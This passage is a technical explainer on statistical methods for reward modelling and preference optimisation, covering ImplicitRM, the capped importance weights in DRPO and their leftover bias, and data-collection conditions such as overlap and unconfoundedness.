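where $\hat y_i$ is the model's estimate of $y$, and $q_i$ is 1 for a copied response and $\phi_i$ for any other. An uncopied response thus counts as partly liked and partly disliked. A second network estimates $t$ with a matching loss. Training alternates between computing $q$ from the current estimates and updating both networks.

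In ImplicitRM, each $q$ lies between 0 and 1, so no single record can dominate. The formula has no inverse weights or cap, and its only stabilizer is a small smoothing constant. A team that instead weighted each copy by $1/t$ might need to cap the weights, which could reverse a ranking. Suppose 70% of users like a conversational answer and 50% like one containing code, but $t$ is 2% for the first and 20% for the second. The copy rates are then 1.4% and 10%. Multiplying them by the weights of 50 and 5 recovers 70% and 50%. With weights capped at 10, the estimates are 14% and 50%, so the less popular answer appears far better.

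Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if every $\phi$ is correct. However, copies reveal only the product $yt$. A copy rate of 6% could mean that 60% of users like the response and 10% act, or that 10% like it and 60% act. It follows from the formulas that training can settle on either. Whenever $yt$ matches the copy rate, the average of $q$ is

$$yt+(1-yt)\,\phi = yt + y(1-t) = y,$$

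so the loss tells the model to keep whatever estimate of $y$ it already has. The two losses are also symmetric, so swapping $y$ and $t$ fits the copies equally well. The starting values of the networks, or restrictions on the functions they can represent, have to settle the matter. More copies of the same kind would not.

The experiments simulated user feedback using three datasets with explicit ratings. The researchers split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, and hid most of this information from the reward model. They then measured how much of the variation in the true labels the model explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect).

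| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied responses as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Basic doubly robust method | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best other competitor | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse weights helped little here because that baseline also counts every response a user didn't copy as a dislike, and reweighting wrong labels doesn't correct them. ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, although a competitor had a lower average absolute error on two of them.

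The simulation is a weak test of the problem with propensities. Simulated users always acted on responses they liked and acted half the time on those they disliked, and the team then hid a random share of the copies. Acting on a disliked response left no record, so every liked response had the same chance of producing a copy. Real users copy factual answers much more often than conversational ones, and the simulation as described left out that difference. Freezing the network that estimates $t$ lowered $R^2$ on HelpSteer from 0.31 to 0.22, but a frozen estimate could be wrong even if the true chance were the same for every response.

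The team also trained language models with the resulting reward models and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to measure how often the language models responded safely to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 93% with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best competitor and 84% with the reward model that treated uncopied responses as disliked. These scores don't show whether the model serves silent users better.

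ImplicitRM would not help the rare voters in the earlier example, because its propensity depends on the prompt and response but not on the user. Suppose both groups copy responses they like at the same rates as they voted, and ImplicitRM correctly estimates that 8.1% of users act on average. Its estimate of how many users like a response would still give frequent voters' opinions 98.8% of the weight and rare voters' opinions 1.2%. Correcting that would require information about who each user is.

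### Doubly Robust Preference Optimization

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) applies propensity methods to responses instead of users. The propensity is the probability that the model used to generate the dataset's responses would produce a given response. The paper's method, Doubly Robust Preference Optimization (DRPO), therefore corrects for which responses annotators saw, but not for who the annotators were.

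DRPO looks for the policy whose responses people would most often prefer to those of the reference policy, which also generated the responses in the data. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $Z$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat g(y, y')$ be a preference model's estimate of the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The estimated win rate of a policy $\pi$ is the average over the data of

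$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_2)\big]\;+\;w(y_1)\,\big[Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The average includes every pair in both orders. The first component samples new responses from the policy and uses the preference model to estimate how likely they are to be preferred. The second corrects this estimate using the differences between the preference model's predictions and the annotators' choices, multiplied by the importance weight $w$.

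This is the doubly robust estimator from causal inference, with the preference model in place of the outcome model. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the preference model or the estimated reference policy is right. If both are wrong, the bias is at most proportional to the product of their errors. The same protection extends to training, where the policy that maximizes the estimate approaches the best available policy as the data grow and the KL penalty shrinks. The corresponding bounds for other methods depend on the error of a single component, which is the reward model for PPO and the reference policy for DPO.

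All of this requires a form of overlap called coverage, which caps the ratio of any response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The method rewards responses for beating the reference policy's responses, so when users disagree, it favors a high Borda count over a high average reward, even if both components are perfect.

### What the cap leaves uncorrected

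During training, Xu and colleagues limit $w$ to between 0.04 and 2.5 and treat it as a constant when computing gradients. Responses outside the range still contribute a gradient, so this is capping, as in CISPO, although they call it clipping. They describe the range as "fairly casual (and wide)", but $w$ is the ratio for a whole response. In a 128-token summary, the longest they allowed, $w$ reaches 2.5 when the tokens become 0.7% more probable on average.

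Their guarantee covers the formula without the cap. The effect of the cap can be derived from the same formula, though this derivation is not one of their theorems. Suppose the reference policy is right, and let $g^*$ be the true probability that people prefer one response to another. The average of $Z$ on a pair is $g^*$, so the average correction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,(g^*-\hat g)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[g^*-\hat g\big],$$

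which is exactly what the first component got wrong. Replacing $w$ with the capped weight $\tilde w$ removes part of that correction and leaves

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w-\tilde w)\,(\hat g-g^*)\big].$$

The bias that remains after capping is the average of the preference model's error multiplied by the part of the weight that the cap removed. This bias is zero if the preference model is right, however low the cap. The method needs the weights only when the preference model is wrong, and the cap then weakens the protection they provide. Trimming causes a similar but more severe loss of double robustness in medical studies.

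The gradient has the same bias, so the cap also affects what the model learns. For a response whose ratio exceeds 2.5, training proceeds as if its win rate were

$$\hat g+\frac{2.5}{w}\,(g^*-\hat g).$$

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses have an unusual style that wins 80% of comparisons, but the preference model predicts 30%. Other responses win about half the time, and the preference model is right about them. At first $w$ is 1, so the correction fully offsets the preference model's error, and training makes the style more common. By the time the style makes up 10% of responses, $w$ is 10 and the apparent win rate has fallen to 42.5%, so training makes the style less common. Without a KL penalty, its share would settle at about 6%, where the apparent win rate is 50%. With exact weights, its share would keep growing.

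More data wouldn't fix this. DRPO's cap can change which policy training converges to, because DRPO compares the policy being trained with the same reference policy throughout, whereas PPO's ratios return to 1 with each new batch.

When users disagree, a Bradley-Terry preference model can be wrong even with unlimited data. The correction would then pull the policy back toward the choices people made, and the cap would weaken that pull for responses that training had made much more common. Xu and colleagues discuss clipping mainly as a way to control variance, but they add that it only partly does so and that high variance may remain a concern when the trained policy is far from the reference policy.

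### What the DRPO experiments show

One experiment tested the estimated win rate directly. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complete movie reviews and used an automatic sentiment classifier's output as the ground truth. They deliberately broke the preference model, the reference policy, or both. The broken preference model gave random answers, and the broken reference policy was the model before fine-tuning. The table shows the estimate's mean squared error.

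| Correct components | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Only the preference model | 0.067 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Only the reference policy | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Neither | 0.265 | 0.069 | 0.046 |

One correct component is clearly better than none. But when only the reference policy was right, the mean squared error leveled off near 0.017, equivalent to missing the true win rate by about 13 percentage points. Six times as much data should cut the mean squared error of an unbiased estimate to about a sixth, and when only the preference model was right, the error fell to an eighth.

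Leftover bias from the cap would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause. The researchers capped the weights at 100 when the reference policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong. They say they chose looser limits than in training to better demonstrate double robustness. If a cap of 100 can leave a noticeable bias, a cap of 2.5 could leave more.

DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, as judged by a GPT-4o model. It also substantially outperformed PPO and ordinary DPO. The reference policy was somewhat wrong on this task because its developers had trained it on a filtered part of the data.

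The other task was dialogue, using Anthropic's human-labeled data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the result depended on the preference model. With a Bradley-Terry model, DRPO beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and performed about as well as DPO. It did better with a more flexible preference model that can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. This fits the derivation, since a better preference model leaves less error for the capped correction to fix. But all of these runs used the same cap, so they don't show how much the cap matters.

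### Data that would make the weights trustworthy

Whether a team caps its weights matters less if the weights are wrong from the start. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the conditions preference data must meet for a reward model to work on new prompts and users. Two of these conditions are unconfoundedness and overlap, which medical studies also need.

Confounding arises because users choose their own prompts. In the earlier example, medical experts ask niche questions and like jargon. A reward model that receives the prompt but no information about the user may learn to score jargon higher on niche questions, even when a worried patient asks them. Recording whether each user is an expert would let the team separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the question, but only if some patients in the data asked niche questions. Otherwise there is no overlap, and weighting can't supply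 patients' preferences on those questions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested such a failure in a case study. With no overlap between types of user and types of prompt, the reward model's accuracy on mismatched prompts was just below 55%, barely better than guessing. More data of the same kind would not have included the missing combinations.

They recommend allocating prompts and responses at random across a representative population, so that what people want doesn't affect what they judge. The team then sets the probabilities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them from behavior and can keep them high enough that no weight becomes extreme. They would also record context about each user and ask people to give reasons for their choices. Context would show that rare voters are a separate group, and reasons would help distinguish someone who wants jargon from someone who wants a correct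 answer. They suggest targeted interventions to collect any combinations that are still missing.

Random allocation doesn't make people answer, so the response rate still limits what a team can conclude. In the earlier example, 70% of users were satisfied but only 4.4% of all users reacted. If the team assumes nothing about the silent users, those reactions are compatible with any overall satisfaction rate from 1.4% to 97%. If the team instead asks a random sample of users, and 60% answer, 70% of them positively, the true rate must lie between 42% and 82%, apart from sampling error, whatever the rest think.
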